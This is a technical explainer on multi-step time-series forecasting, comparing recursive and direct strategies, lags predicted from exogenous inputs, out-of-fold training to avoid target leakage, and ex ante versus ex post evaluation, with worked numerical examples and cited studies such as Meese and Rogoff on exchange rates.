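| No seasonal adjustment | 23.71 | 23.06 | 21.55 |
| Seasonal patterns removed | 21.39 | 21.65 | 20.27 |
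| Seasonal patterns removed, inputs selected | 21.39 | 21.54 | 20.28 |

Ben Taieb and colleagues tested 12 configurations on both this period and an earlier one. The multi-output method beat the other two in all 24 comparisons, and recursive forecasting beat direct forecasting in 20. In the configuration shown in the last row, statistical tests confirmed both differences. The ranking on the earlier period mostly carried over to the final one, which supports choosing a strategy on validation data.

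A hybrid method did worst, with an error of 40.37 without seasonal adjustment. It uses a separate model for each day and adds the forecasts for all earlier days to that model's inputs. By the last day there are 55 extra inputs, which probably makes similar stretches of the series hard to find. After seasonal adjustment the error fell to 21.58, close to the recursive and direct results.

The study is useful mainly as history, because it covers only one learning method and one kind of short series. It also doesn't separate the effect of predicting many outputs at once from the effect of using the same number of neighbors for all of them.

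Many neural networks now forecast in blocks. Larger blocks mean fewer recursive runs but also change what the network has to learn, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *One Patch, Three Roles*. They froze a network that forecasts recursively and trained small add-ons to produce later blocks in the same run. Some add-ons learned from the true future values and others from the frozen network's own recursive forecasts. Those trained on the recursive forecasts were more accurate in 15 of 21 comparisons, probably because these forecasts leave out unpredictable shocks and so are easier to learn. But they also copy the frozen network's mistakes, so a model that produces many steps in one run can still have recursive errors.

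### When the one-step model is right

The choice between recursive and direct forecasting depends mainly on whether the one-step model has the right form, how much training data there is, and how long the horizon is. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) works out the trade-off for linear systems by comparing a one-step model run recursively, direct models, and a one-step model trained on its errors over several steps.

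If the model has the right form and the latest reading contains everything relevant, the recursive one-step model has the smallest expected error when the training record is long. Take the simplest case, with one lag, a memory coefficient a and no exogenous input. Their formulas then give the extra error from estimating the coefficients with N training rows, h steps ahead and with shocks of variance 1:

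recursive: h² a^(2(h−1)) / N

direct: [1 + 3a² + 5a⁴ + … + (2h−1) a^(2(h−1))] / N.

The odd numbers from 1 to 2h − 1 add up to h². The recursive formula therefore multiplies all of them by the power of a with the smallest value, while the direct formula multiplies most of them by larger powers. With a = 0.9 and h = 24, the extra error is 4.5/N for the recursive model and 48.2/N for the direct one. The two errors become equal as a approaches 1, although Somalwar and colleagues show that this need not happen in systems with several variables.

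Including x widens the gap. The recursive model has two coefficients to estimate, while the direct model for hour 24 has 25: one for the midnight reading and one for each hour's x. Applying the general formulas to the running example gives these approximate error variances at step 24:

| Training data | Recursive | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (336 hours) | 5.32 | 5.75 |
| One year (8,760 hours) | 5.23 | 5.25 |

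With a year of data, the difference is negligible. With two weeks, the direct model's error variance is about 8% higher, though the formulas are less accurate for such a short record.

The one-step model trained on several steps falls between the other two. It has as few coefficients as the ordinary one-step model, but it learns from errors that contain more accumulated noise. Training on rollouts can help a flexible network, but it is therefore a disadvantage when the one-step model is already right.

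### When the one-step model is wrong

Errors in the readings can reverse the order and make the direct forecast more accurate than the recursive one. If the running example has no x and the meters add an independent error of variance 1 to every reading, a regression of each reading on the previous one gives a weight of about 0.76 instead of 0.9, because the noise makes each reading a less reliable predictor of the next. Over six hours, recursion reduces the weight to 0.76^6, or about 0.19. The best weight for a six-hour forecast from one noisy reading is 0.45, which a direct model can estimate from its own training rows. The direct forecast has an error variance of 5.01, compared with 5.44 for the recursive one.

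Recursion applies the reduction due to noise six times, while the direct model applies it once. This helps explain why direct forecasting tended to do better with large measurement errors in the simulations by Green and colleagues, where the bias in the one-step coefficients also grew with those errors.

Somalwar and colleagues prove the reversal for linear systems where the forecaster has only noisy, partial measurements and uses only the latest one. In the limit of unlimited data, the direct model is at least as accurate as the one-step model trained on several steps, which is at least as accurate as the ordinary one-step model. With a short record, the direct model's larger estimation error can still outweigh this advantage. In one of their examples, the system's decay factor is 0.9 per step, but the estimated one-step coefficient settles at 0.99, so the recursive forecast hardly fades.

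In simulations of a nonlinear system, with 200 datasets of 300 observations each and horizons of 5 to 25 steps, the one-step model did better when the forecaster could observe the full system. The direct model did better when the observations were partial and noisy. These experiments did not test the common remedy of giving the one-step model more lags, which can help because several noisy readings together reveal more about the true level than one does.

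Longer lags made a large difference in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006). The paper forecasts 170 monthly US economic series, mostly covering 1959 to 2002, with direct models and recursive models, which economists call "iterated". For each month from 1979, it re-estimates every model on data up to that month and forecasts 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. The table gives the average ratio of the direct model's mean squared error to the recursive model's, so values above 1 favor recursion.

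| Series and number of lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 170 series, 4 lags | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| All 170 series, 12 lags | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| 35 price, wage and money series, 4 lags | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 35 price, wage and money series, 12 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

Direct forecasting had a clear advantage only for prices, wages and money, and only when the models used four lags. The advantage disappeared with twelve lags. Marcellino and colleagues suggest that the best forecasts of these series depend on values from far back, so a four-lag model has the wrong form. Earlier theoretical work tended to favor direct forecasting on the grounds that simple models are rarely right and direct forecasts suffer less when the model is wrong. In these data, the errors from estimating the direct models usually outweighed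 that benefit.

The disadvantage of direct forecasting grew with the horizon. At 24 months, a recursive method gave the smallest error for about 80% of the series, and for a tenth of the series the direct model's error was at least 20% larger than the recursive model's. Long horizons leave direct models with little independent data. In 1979, twenty years of records contained only ten separate two-year periods, although the training table had more than 200 rows. Neighboring rows share most of their shocks. In the supplier's table for h = 24, two consecutive targets share 23 of 24.

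In *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* (2010), Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann used the same 170 series and also found that recursive forecasts were best overall among models using only a series' own past, especially at long horizons. They then adjusted how they fitted the direct models and chose their lags to account for the overlap between training rows. Both changes improved the direct forecasts in most cases, so part of the direct models' disadvantage comes from fitting them as if their training rows were independent.

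## What happens when observed lags are replaced by lags predicted from exogenous inputs?

Direct and long-lag models avoid leakage by using only readings on file. An analyst who wants to keep the short lags can use exogenous-only predicted lags instead. The full procedure is:

1. Fit a first model, f₁, of demand on exogenous inputs, using only rows from the training period.
2. Predict demand for every hour of the test period at once: ỹ(t) = f₁(x(t), x(t−1), …).
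3. Shift the predictions down to make the lag columns, so that lag 1 in row t is ỹ(t−1) and lag 24 is ỹ(t−24). Compute any rolling features from the same predictions.
4. Fit a second model, f₂, on training rows with lag columns made in the same way.
5. Run f₂ once on the whole test table: ŷ(t) = f₂(ỹ(t−1), …, ỹ(t−d), x(t)).

No step uses a demand reading from the test period, so the lag columns cannot leak, however long the forecast. This holds only if no exogenous column contains the target in another form. The inputs must also be available when the forecast is due (see the next section).

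In the three hours used earlier, x was 1, 0 and 0.5. A first model that uses only the current hour's x predicts 1 for 1 a.m. and 0 for 2 a.m. The second model uses these predictions as lags, so it forecasts 0.9 × 1 + 0 = 0.90 for 2 a.m. and 0.9 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.50 for 3 a.m. Demand was 1.52 and 1.07, so the errors are 0.62 and 0.57. The recursive forecasts had larger errors, 1.00 and 1.70, but the difference is due to luck. The predicted lags leave out the high midnight reading, and the negative shocks that followed happened to cancel most of its effect.

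### Predicted lags contain no new information

Applying the running example's equation repeatedly splits demand into a part due to x and a part due to shocks:

y(t) = m(t) + v(t)

m(t) = x(t) + 0.9 x(t−1) + 0.81 x(t−2) + …

v(t) = e(t) + 0.9 e(t−1) + 0.81 e(t−2) + …

Each part has a variance of 5.26. An observed lag contains both m(t−1) and v(t−1). A lag predicted from x can contain at most m(t−1), because x is independent of the shocks. The final forecast is therefore a function of x alone, so no second model, however flexible, can bring the error below 5.26.

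How close it comes depends on how many hours of x the first model uses. The table gives the mean squared error of the first model alone and of the second model, which adds the current x to the predicted lag.

| Hours of x in the first model | First model alone | After the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the current hour) | 9.53 | 8.72 |
| 6 | 6.75 | 6.47 |
| 12 | 5.68 | 5.60 |
| 24 | 5.30 | 5.29 |
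| All past hours | 5.26 | 5.26 |

If the first model uses only the current x, the predicted lag is a multiple of x(t−1), so the second model gains exactly one more hour of weather. Adding x(t−1) to an ordinary regression would also give 8.72. The second model gains nothing if the first model uses the full history. An analyst should therefore compare the final forecast with the first model's forecast, and with that of a first model given a few more lags of x.

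The second model may still be useful. A first model might combine temperature, hour and holidays into one demand prediction, and a small second model may learn more easily from that number than from the separate columns. An existing model that requires lag columns can also run on predicted lags. These benefits come from how the inputs are structured, and they matter most when the training series is short.

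Repeating the shift brings the method closer to recursion. If the analyst shifts the second model's forecasts and runs the model again, the new forecasts use another hour of x, and the error falls from 8.72 to 8.06. After many passes, the error approaches the free run's 5.26. If the midnight reading also fills the first lag cell on every pass, 24 passes reproduce the recursive forecast for the day exactly.

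Replacing a lag also changes what the weights on x mean. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026), a study of large pretrained forecasting models that accept exogenous inputs, derives this for a predictor that lacks the future values of a variable Z. The predictor replaces Z with its best linear estimate from x, written gx. If x has a weight of β and Z a weight of γ, a one-unit change in x moves the forecast by

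β + γg

instead of β. Lagged demand can play the part of Z. Suppose that x has a correlation of 0.5 from one hour to the next, as weather might. The best estimate of the previous hour's demand from the current x is then 0.91x, and the weight on x becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0.91 = 1.82. This is the right weight for forecasting, because a high x usually follows other high values. But if x were something the supplier controls, such as a price, raising it by one unit for one hour would change that hour's demand by only 1.

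Other two-stage methods do use the target's past. In *Two-Stage Framework for Seasonal Time Series Forecasting* (Xu, Wen and Sun, 2021), the first stage learns the structure of a window beyond the forecast horizon, and the second stage uses it to improve the forecast within the horizon. The limit of 5.26 does not apply to such a design, because its first stage can use the latest readings.

### Errors that do not build up

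In a recursive forecast, each error becomes part of the next input. A predicted lag passes on the first model's error once. If Ẽ is the first model's error, the error of the final forecast is

E(t) = 0.9 Ẽ(t−1) + e(t).

The final forecast is not an input to any later row, so E(t) never enters E(t+1).

Using predicted lags limits the damage from wrong weights. If the second model gives lag 1 a weight of 1.0 instead of 0.9, the recursive error reaches 24.97 after 24 steps. With lags predicted from the full history of x, the same mistake gives an error of 5.32 at every step, compared with 5.26 for the correct weight. A weight of 1.05 would make the recursive forecast diverge, but the error with predicted lags would be only 5.38. Predicted lags also limit the effect of a constant bias. If the one-step model is always 0.2 too high, the recursive forecast ends up 2.0 too high. With predicted lags,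 the bias is at most 0.38 if both models are 0.2 too high.

Replacing observed lags with predicted ones makes the forecast less accurate in the first hours. The next table assumes that the analyst puts the midnight reading in the first lag cell, since it is on file.

| Step h | 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive lags | 1.00 | 1.81 | 3.78 | 4.84 | 5.23 |
| Lags predicted from all past x | 1.00 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
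| Lags predicted from the current x | 1.00 | 8.72 | 8.72 | 8.72 | 8.72 |

In a recursive forecast, the midnight reading keeps some influence for most of the day. When lags are predicted from exogenous inputs, it affects only the first row, and the error jumps at step 2. A 24-hour forecast needs predictions only for lags shorter than 24 hours.

The statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) criticizes forecasts from exogenous inputs alone because they ignore past outcomes and because their standard error is the same at step 10 as at step 100, although a distant outcome should be much harder to predict. A constant standard error would be badly wrong for a random walk, but in the running example the second objection matters only on the first day, because the best possible error variance is 5.23 at step 24 and 5.26 at step 100.

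### Simulation and prediction in engineering

Schoukens and Ljung call a model a simulation model if its output depends only on past inputs, and a prediction model if it also depends on past measured outputs. A forecast made with lags predicted only from exogenous inputs is a simulation in this sense, although it takes two models to produce it. Engineers use simulation to find out how a system would behave in new situations without running the experiment.

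Schoukens and Ljung also explain when past outputs improve a prediction. They write the measured output as the response to the inputs plus a disturbance, v(t). If the disturbance is white noise, with values unrelated from one step to the next, past outputs add nothing to the simulation, which is already the best possible prediction. If the disturbance is correlated over time, a predictor can estimate its recent values by subtracting the simulated output from the measured one, then use them to predict part of the next value.

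Two variations on the running example show how much this matters. In the noisy-meter series, x has the same lasting effect as before, but the only disturbance is a fresh measurement error u(t) of variance 1 in each reading, so y(t) = m(t) + u(t). In the lingering-disturbance series, x affects only its own hour, while the shocks fade slowly as before, so y(t) = x(t) + v(t). The first error column below gives results for a linear one-step model that uses observed lag 1 and the current x.

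| Series | Observed lag 1, one step ahead | Lags predicted from all past x, any step |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1.00 | 5.26 |
| Noisy meter | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| Lingering disturbance | 1.68 | 5.26 |

For the noisy meter, the predicted lag is better than the observed one, even one step ahead, because the observed lag brings the previous hour's measurement error into the forecast. Schoukens and Ljung therefore call a simulation model the natural choice when sensor noise dominates. When the disturbance comes from unknown inputs to the system, as in the running example, they recommend prediction for control, where recent outputs are available.

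A model with one observed lag also assumes that the effect of x and the effect of the shocks carry forward with the same weight. This is right for the running example and wrong for the other two series. Schoukens and Ljung compared two linear models of the Duffing oscillator, the vibrating circuit described earlier: an ARX model, which makes this assumption, and a Box–Jenkins model, which describes the disturbance separately. Their simulation errors were almost identical, but the Box–Jenkins model had much smaller one-step errors, especially when the vibrations were large. Measurement noise was well below 1% in these recordings, so most of the "disturbance" was the stiffening of the spring, which neither linear model could represent.

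### First-stage predictions that contain the answer

The second model needs predicted lags for its training rows as well as its test rows. The easy way to get them is to fit the first model on the training period and then predict the same period, but a flexible model's predictions for rows it was trained on contain part of the recorded target. For example, a decision tree grown until every training row has its own leaf returns each row's demand exactly. Shifting these predictions down by one hour gives a column of observed lags, even though the code never copies the target column.

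A random forest does this less completely. Each tree trains on a random draw of the rows, and about 63% of the trees train on any given row. In an idealized version, the forest predicts m(t) plus 63% of v(t) for a training row, but only m(t) for a new row. The table compares three linear second models, trained on such lags, on observed lags, and on honest predictions. In every case, the lags for new data come from x alone.

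| Lag column used in training | Running example: training error | Running example: new data | Lingering disturbance: training error | Lingering disturbance: new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1.00 | 5.26 | 1.68 | 5.84 |
| Forest's predictions for its own training rows | 1.42 | 5.38 | 2.38 | 6.20 |
| Predictions for rows the first model did not train on | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

When the predicted lags come from the forest's own training rows, the second model appears far more accurate than it will be in use. In the running example, the forecasts are only slightly worse. In the lingering-disturbance series, they are 18% worse than the first model's, because the second model has learned to rely on a trace of past shocks that new predicted lags do not contain. A real forest would probably do even worse, since a model that memorizes noise also makes poorer predictions for new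 rows.

This leak is only in the training rows, so it will show up as a gap between training and test error if the test table is built correctly. It is harder to notice if the analyst uses the training error to decide whether to include the second stage.

Out-of-fold prediction fixes this by predicting each training row with a copy of the first model that did not train on that row. The supplier's analyst could divide the training year into twelve months. To predict March, the analyst fits the first model on the other eleven months, leaving out a short gap on either side of March, then repeats this for each month. The analyst joins the twelve sets of predictions and shifts them to get the lag columns. For the test period, the analyst fits the first model on the whole training year.

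The blocks have to be contiguous. If the analyst held out hours at random, the model predicting 5 a.m. would have trained on 4 a.m. and 6 a.m. of the same day. Given the date as an input, a tree could return the demand in those neighboring hours, which shares most of its shocks with demand at 5 a.m. The gap deals with the same problem at the edges of each block. In the running example, a shock's effect falls to 8% of its original size after one day and 0.6% after two, so a two-day gap is ample.

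Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) use this method in *DeCo* to forecast traffic flow, road occupancy and speed an hour ahead from Californian road sensor data. They first train a separate network for each of the three quantities. A small second model then corrects each forecast, using all three forecasts and the past hour's measurements. Yin and colleagues explain that if this second model were trained on the networks' predictions for their own training data, it would learn to correct smaller errors than those that occur in use.

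They divide the training data into 12 contiguous blocks and predict each block with networks trained on the other 11. For each block, they remove every training window that overlaps the times to be predicted. They also fill in missing training inputs without using values from the held-out times, and compute the scaling factors only from data that the network may train on. The final forecast averages the corrected outputs of the 12 trained copies. In a simpler version with one network per quantity, the second model reduced the mean absolute error by a median of 2.1%. Training the second model on predictions that are too good could easily erase a gain of that size.

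In this scheme the forecast for an early block comes from networks that trained on later blocks. Kazemzadeh and Naderi set a stricter standard, calling for out-of-fold forecasts in time order that match the intended task. Their design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales feeds the output of Prophet, a program that models trend, seasons and holidays, into tree models. For a first model based only on x, training on later months is harmless if demand responds to the weather in the same way all year. If the response is changing, later months make the predictions used to train the second model better than the test predictions will be. Training only on earlier months avoids this, but the first months then have no predictions, so the second model loses those rows.

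Kazemzadeh and Naderi also warn about fitting a yearly pattern to a single year of data. A flexible yearly curve may absorb passing events, such as one bad week in March, because the data include no second March for comparison. This is the same fault, here in a model whose only input is the calendar.

### Training on one kind of lag and forecasting with another

An analyst may skip the training predictions, fit the second model on observed lags, and use predicted lags only for the test. The top row of the last table shows the result for linear models. This shortcut does no harm in the running example, because the weight of 0.9 is right for both kinds of lag. In the lingering-disturbance series, the error is 11% above the first model's. The second model learned a weight of 0.76 on the previous reading, which is useful because that reading contains v(t−1). The predicted lag contains only x(t−1),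 which has no effect on the current hour. A recursive forecast with the same weights would do worse, with an error of 6.60 in a long free run.

Like recursive forecasts, predicted lags vary less than readings. This causes a further problem for nonlinear models, which may rarely use what they learned about extreme values. Suppose a decision tree trained on observed lags has a branch for hours after very high demand, when lag 1 is above 5. If x and the shocks are normally distributed, about 6.2% of the training rows go into that branch. Only 1.5% of the test rows do when lags are predicted from all past x, and practically none do when lags are predicted from the current x.

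*ForecastedFeatureForecaster*, a component of the Python forecasting library Yohou, forecasts exogenous features such as prices and then uses those forecasts to predict the target. Its first model predicts these features instead of lags of the target, but the problem of how to train the second model is the same. The default option, "actual", trains the second model on recorded features. The documentation notes that this uses all the data but may cause a mismatch between training and forecasting. The option "predicted" fits the first model on the first half of the record and trains the second model on its predictions for the other half.

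The "predicted" option removes one mismatch but may create another. The documentation's example has 91 days of data and a seven-day forecast. With "predicted", the first model would train on 45 days and forecast the remaining 46 from a single origin, so most of its training forecasts would be much further ahead, and probably less accurate, than those used later. A third option, "rewind", fits the first model on the full record, then goes back to the beginning and predicts the rest in one run. According to the documentation, this uses all the data and still avoids the mismatch. But the first model has already trained on the rows it then predicts, so a flexible model could partly reproduce their recorded values.

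An exogenous-only first model has the advantage that its accuracy doesn't depend on the distance from the origin, so its out-of-fold predictions resemble its test predictions as long as the relationship with x is stable. *Performative Time-Series Forecasting* (2023) describes a two-part forecaster that feeds estimated inputs to its second part in training, validation and testing, because the true future values are often unavailable. But a second model trained only on estimated inputs never learns how to use a real reading. In the lingering-disturbance series it would give lag 1 a weight of zero, so putting the midnight reading in the first lag cell would make no difference.

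### Fitted values in econometrics

Economists replaced lagged outcomes with fitted values for a different purpose, which was to estimate the weights correctly. Their starting point was the distributed lag model, in which past values of x affect the present with fading weights:

y(t) = β [x(t) + λ x(t−1) + λ² x(t−2) + …] + u(t).

It has infinitely many terms but only two unknown numbers, β and λ. The Koyck transformation, named after the Dutch economist Leendert Koyck, turns it into something an economist can fit by regression. Subtracting λ times the equation for y(t−1) cancels everything but one term in x:

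y(t) = λ y(t−1) + β x(t) + u(t) − λ u(t−1).

A single lagged outcome has replaced the whole history of x, but the error now contains u(t−1), which is also part of y(t−1). If the original errors are independent, least squares attributes part of the error to the lagged outcome and estimates λ incorrectly.

The noisy-meter series is a case of this, with β = 1 and λ = 0.9. Least squares gives a weight of 0.76 instead of 0.9, however long the record is. An economist who used this fit to estimate the long-run effect of a permanent one-unit rise in x, which is β/(1 − λ), would get 4.1 when the true value is 10.

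In 1963 the economist Nissan Liviatan proposed using earlier values of x as instruments for lagged y. Aguirre defines instruments as variables that are uncorrelated with the noise but correlated with the output. The simplest form of Liviatan's method regresses y(t−1) on x(t−1) and x(t), then uses the fitted values in place of y(t−1) in the main regression. The fitted values do not contain u(t−1), and the estimate of λ settles at 0.9. These are the first four steps of the predicted-lag procedure, carried out on the training data.

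Whether the corrected weight gives better forecasts depends on how the analyst fills the lags:

| Weight on lag 1 in the noisy-meter series | One step ahead, observed lag | Free run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 (least squares on observed lags) | 1.68 | 2.34 |
| 0.90 (fitted values in place of lags) | 1.81 | 1.00 |

When lags are observed with measurement error, least squares minimizes the one-step error by giving the lag less than its correct weight, which limits how much of the measurement error enters the forecast. A free run uses predicted lags, so no measurement error enters, and only the correct weight reproduces the lasting effect of x. The one-step score therefore again favors the model that is worse in a free run.

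Economists compute the fitted values on the same rows that they use in the main regression, despite the advice to use out-of-fold predictions. This makes no difference with two or three coefficients and thousands of rows, because the fitted values reproduce almost none of the errors. With hundreds of instruments and a short record, they reproduce more of the errors, and the estimate moves back towards the biased 0.76.

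Forgione and Piga (2020), in *Model structures and fitting criteria for system identification with neural networks*, describe the same bias in engineering. A model fitted with noisy measured outputs as its lags is generally biased unless the noise meets conditions they call not particularly realistic, and they saw similar bias in neural networks. Their alternative, output error, feeds the model its own simulated outputs during fitting. The estimates are then unbiased if the model has the right form. These lags change whenever the model's parameters do, which makes fitting by free-run error a harder search, as mentioned earlier.

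Simulating the whole record at every training step is slow, so Forgione and Piga simulate many short stretches. Each stretch needs starting values, and taking them from the readings would reintroduce measurement noise. So they estimate the starting values along with the network's parameters, and penalize disagreement between these values and the simulated output.

### Adding recent errors back

Lags predicted from x leave out what the latest readings show about the shocks, and the analyst can add that information separately. The forecaster compares the midnight reading with the exogenous-only prediction for midnight, and carries the difference forward with a fading weight:

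ŷ(h) = m(h) + 0.9^h [y(0) − m(0)].

If the weather accounts for 1.2 of a midnight reading of 2, shocks account for the remaining 0.8. Correcting the forecast for these shocks adds 0.72 at 1 a.m., 0.47 at 5 a.m. and 0.06 at the next midnight. In the running example, the corrected forecast is identical to the recursive one.

At a horizon of h hours, the correction removes a share 0.81^h of the exogenous-only forecast's error variance, which is 81% at one hour, 28% at six, 8% at twelve and 0.6% at 24. A higher memory coefficient makes the correction last longer. With a coefficient of 0.99, it would still remove 62% after 24 steps.

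Handling x and the errors separately also lets them fade at different speeds, which a single lag weight does not. In the lingering-disturbance series, the exogenous-only forecast is x(h). Adding 0.9^h times the midnight error to it gives a one-step-ahead error variance of 1.00, compared with 1.68 for the model with one observed lag.

Pergantis, Reyes Premer and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting residential electrical panels and service through model predictive control*, used such a hybrid in an occupied house in Indiana. Their controller kept the house's total current within the limits of a small electrical panel, so it had to predict when the electric backup heating would switch on. This required a forecast of the heat the house gains from the sun, people, lights and appliances, and of anything their thermal model missed.

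The exogenous part was a support vector machine with four inputs, which were the hour of the day and forecasts of outdoor temperature, wind and sunshine. Its typical error on validation data was 2.4 kW. It followed the general trend but missed the extreme values when the heat pump defrosted its outdoor unit.

The second part predicted the first part's error from its recent errors. Pergantis and colleagues used direct forecasting, with a separate linear model for each of the next 12 five-minute steps. They stopped at one hour because their tests showed that correcting further ahead added little accuracy. In a 12-hour forecast, the remaining 132 of 144 steps used the exogenous-only prediction without correction.

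They report a typical error of 1.2 kW for the heat pump's output one step ahead. They calculated that output from the heat forecast and measured temperatures, so an error in the forecast produces an equal error in the output. The correction seems to have roughly halved the error at that horizon. The evidence comes from one house over two weeks of validation data. Errors might persist longer in another building, and an analyst can find how far ahead the correction is useful as they did, by checking the gain on validation data at each horizon.

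## Are the exogenous inputs themselves known in advance?

The running example assumes that the supplier knows x, the outside influence on demand, for every hour of the forecast. Lags predicted from exogenous inputs depend most on this assumption, because they have no other source of information. At midnight the supplier knows that tomorrow is a Tuesday and has a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, but has no readings yet from tomorrow's instruments. Last year's file has the day of the week, the temperature and the instrument readings for every hour.

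### Three kinds of input

Yohou's *Exogenous Features*, a page of the forecasting library's documentation, sorts inputs by when their values become available:

| Kind of input | Examples | What the forecaster has at the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Known ahead | Holidays, day of the week, planned maintenance | Values for any future date |
| Forecast by someone else | Weather, competitors' prices | The latest forecast issued by then |
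| Observed afterwards | Sensor readings, settled prices | Readings up to the origin |

The software accepts new values only for the first two kinds when it makes a forecast. Each outside forecast has an issue time, because a weather forecast issued at 6 a.m. for a given hour usually differs from one issued at 9:30 a.m. The software sorts these forecasts by issue time when it splits the data for testing, so a weather forecast issued on Wednesday can't help train a model whose data end on Monday.

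*TopoBrick* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division when forecasting sensor readings in buildings. Its model receives other sensors' readings for the past only, but it receives calendars, schedules and weather forecasts for the forecast period as well. Past readings can still be useful. On two of three buildings, the method beat strong models that also had not been trained on the building.

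Plans need more care than calendars because people change plans. Suppose a shop approves a two-week promotion on April 10 and later cuts it to one week. A test of a forecast issued on April 15, before the cut, has to use the two-week plan, even though today's file shows one week. Kazemzadeh and Naderi accept an approved plan as a known input only if the records show when it became known. They warn that replacing the plan with what eventually happened changes the forecasting problem.

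If nobody supplies a forecast of an input, the forecaster has to produce one. *9.3 Forecasting*, a section of an online textbook, suggests either modelling the input separately or assuming values for it. Its example forecasts US consumption over eight quarters by assuming that income grows at its average rate over the past forty years. The assumed income has none of the swings that a test on recorded income would include.

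### Ex ante and ex post scores

An ex ante forecast uses only information available when the forecaster issues it, including information about the inputs. An ex post forecast also uses later information about the inputs, usually their recorded values, but no later values of the target. *5.6 Forecasting with regression*, from the same textbook, explains that comparing the two shows whether errors come from poor forecasts of the inputs or from a poor model.

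An ex post forecast with recursive lags has no target leakage if the inputs do not react to the target, but it can still be far more accurate than any forecast the supplier could have issued. The next table uses the correct model of the running example, with recursive lags from midnight. In the middle row, the supplier has an hourly forecast of x with independent errors of variance 0.25, a quarter of the variance of x.

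| What the supplier knows about future x | Error variance, 1 step | Error variance, 24 steps | 24-step average | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded values (ex post) | 1.00 | 5.23 | 4.33 | 0.59 |
| A good forecast (ex ante) | 1.25 | 6.54 | 5.42 | 0.49 |
| Nothing (ex ante) | 2.00 | 10.46 | 8.67 | 0.18 |

Without a forecast of x, the average error doubles from 4.33 to 8.67. The best guess for each future x is then its mean, zero, so the effect of x on demand adds to the error exactly as the shocks do. With lags predicted from all past x, the average error rises by the same amount, from 5.26 to 9.60.

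The ex post score of 4.33 shows how well the equation turns weather into demand. The ex ante scores are evidence of how accurate the supplier's actual forecasts would be. Confusing the two can lead to a bad choice of inputs. A model that ignores the weather and multiplies the midnight reading by 0.9 for every hour has an average error of 8.67, so adding the weather appears to halve the error ex post. But a supplier with no weather forecast would gain nothing from adding it.

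Weather forecasts also tend to be wrong in the same direction for hours at a time, which the middle row leaves out. If the forecast of x is 0.5 too high in every hour, the demand forecast is 2.3 too high after six hours and 4.6 too high after 24, when the typical error from shocks is only 2.3. To include such errors in a test, the analyst needs an archive of the weather forecasts issued at the time, rather than recorded weather.

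### Exchange rates: a generous test that the models failed

The best-known ex post test comes from economics. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested three structural models, which explain exchange rates by economic inputs. Depending on the model, the inputs included trade balances and differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation. The paper compared these models with a random walk, which uses today's exchange rate as its forecast.

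Meese and Rogoff used monthly data from March 1973 to June 1981. From November 1976, they re-estimated every model each month and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. The structural models needed future values of their inputs, so they supplied the recorded ones "to give these models the benefit of the doubt". This addressed the possible defense that the models explain exchange rates well and forecast badly only because their inputs are hard to predict.

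The models still did not beat the random walk. The table gives typical errors twelve months ahead, approximately in percent, for versions that use price levels instead of money supplies. The main versions did no better than the random walk either.

| Exchange rate | Random walk | Frenkel–Bilson | Dornbusch–Frankel | Hooper–Morton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
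| Dollar/yen | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Dollar/pound | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Dollar against a group of currencies | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

A few variants did slightly better than the random walk for particular currencies and horizons. The largest such gain Meese and Rogoff mention for a structural model is about 2%.

An ex post failure is more informative than an ex post success. If the structural models had won, they might have won only because they were given next year's interest rates. They lost even with that advantage, so poor forecasts of the inputs could not explain the result. Meese and Rogoff were left with other explanations, such as too little data, relationships that changed during the 1970s, or models of the wrong form.

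They were strict about excluding other information from the future. They used data without seasonal adjustment, partly because the usual adjustment methods use data from later months. An analyst who downloads an adjusted series today may therefore put information from later months into an input column that looks harmless.

*The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, a companion study by Meese and Rogoff, tested whether errors in estimating the coefficients were to blame. Even with coefficients taken from economic theory and earlier research, the models failed at horizons under twelve months. A 1985 follow-up, *Was it Real?*, repeated the test with recorded inputs and found the models still behind the random walk, though "somewhat less badly" in more recent data. Moosa and Burns (2015), in *Demystifying the Meese–Rogoff Puzzle*, object that the result holds only for measures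 based on the size of the errors. A model with larger errors than the random walk could still help predict whether a currency will rise or fall.

The inputs may also have contained information about the exchange rate itself. For example, a central bank may raise interest rates because its currency is falling, so the recorded interest rate reflects the movement the model is meant to forecast. Meese and Rogoff note that such a link could in principle improve the forecasts, which would make their test even more generous. An estimation method that ignored this feedback often forecast slightly better than one designed to remove it, but its coefficients less often had the sign that theory predicts, perhaps partly because of the feedback.

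### Inputs that react to the target

Feedback is stronger in a building with thermostats. Many offices control each zone's temperature with a variable air volume box, which regulates the flow of cool air into the zone. When the room gets warmer than its setting, the box lets in more air, so the recorded airflow is high because the room is warm. If a box raised its flow evenly from minimum to maximum between 72°F and 75°F, a flow reading halfway between minimum and maximum would mean the room was at 73.5°F.

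Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Time-series Forecast for Indoor Zone Air Temperature with Long Horizons*, list airflow among their inputs. They also give a simplified formula for cooling demand:

cooling demand = airflow × heat capacity of air × (room temperature − setting).

Anyone who knows the cooling demand, the airflow and the setting can calculate the room temperature. Sun and colleagues describe their inputs as readings from the preceding weeks, which a forecaster would have. The problem arises when a model receives the airflow recorded at the time it is predicting. Such a model may count as "exogenous-only" because it has no temperature column, but the airflow still gives it information about the temperature.

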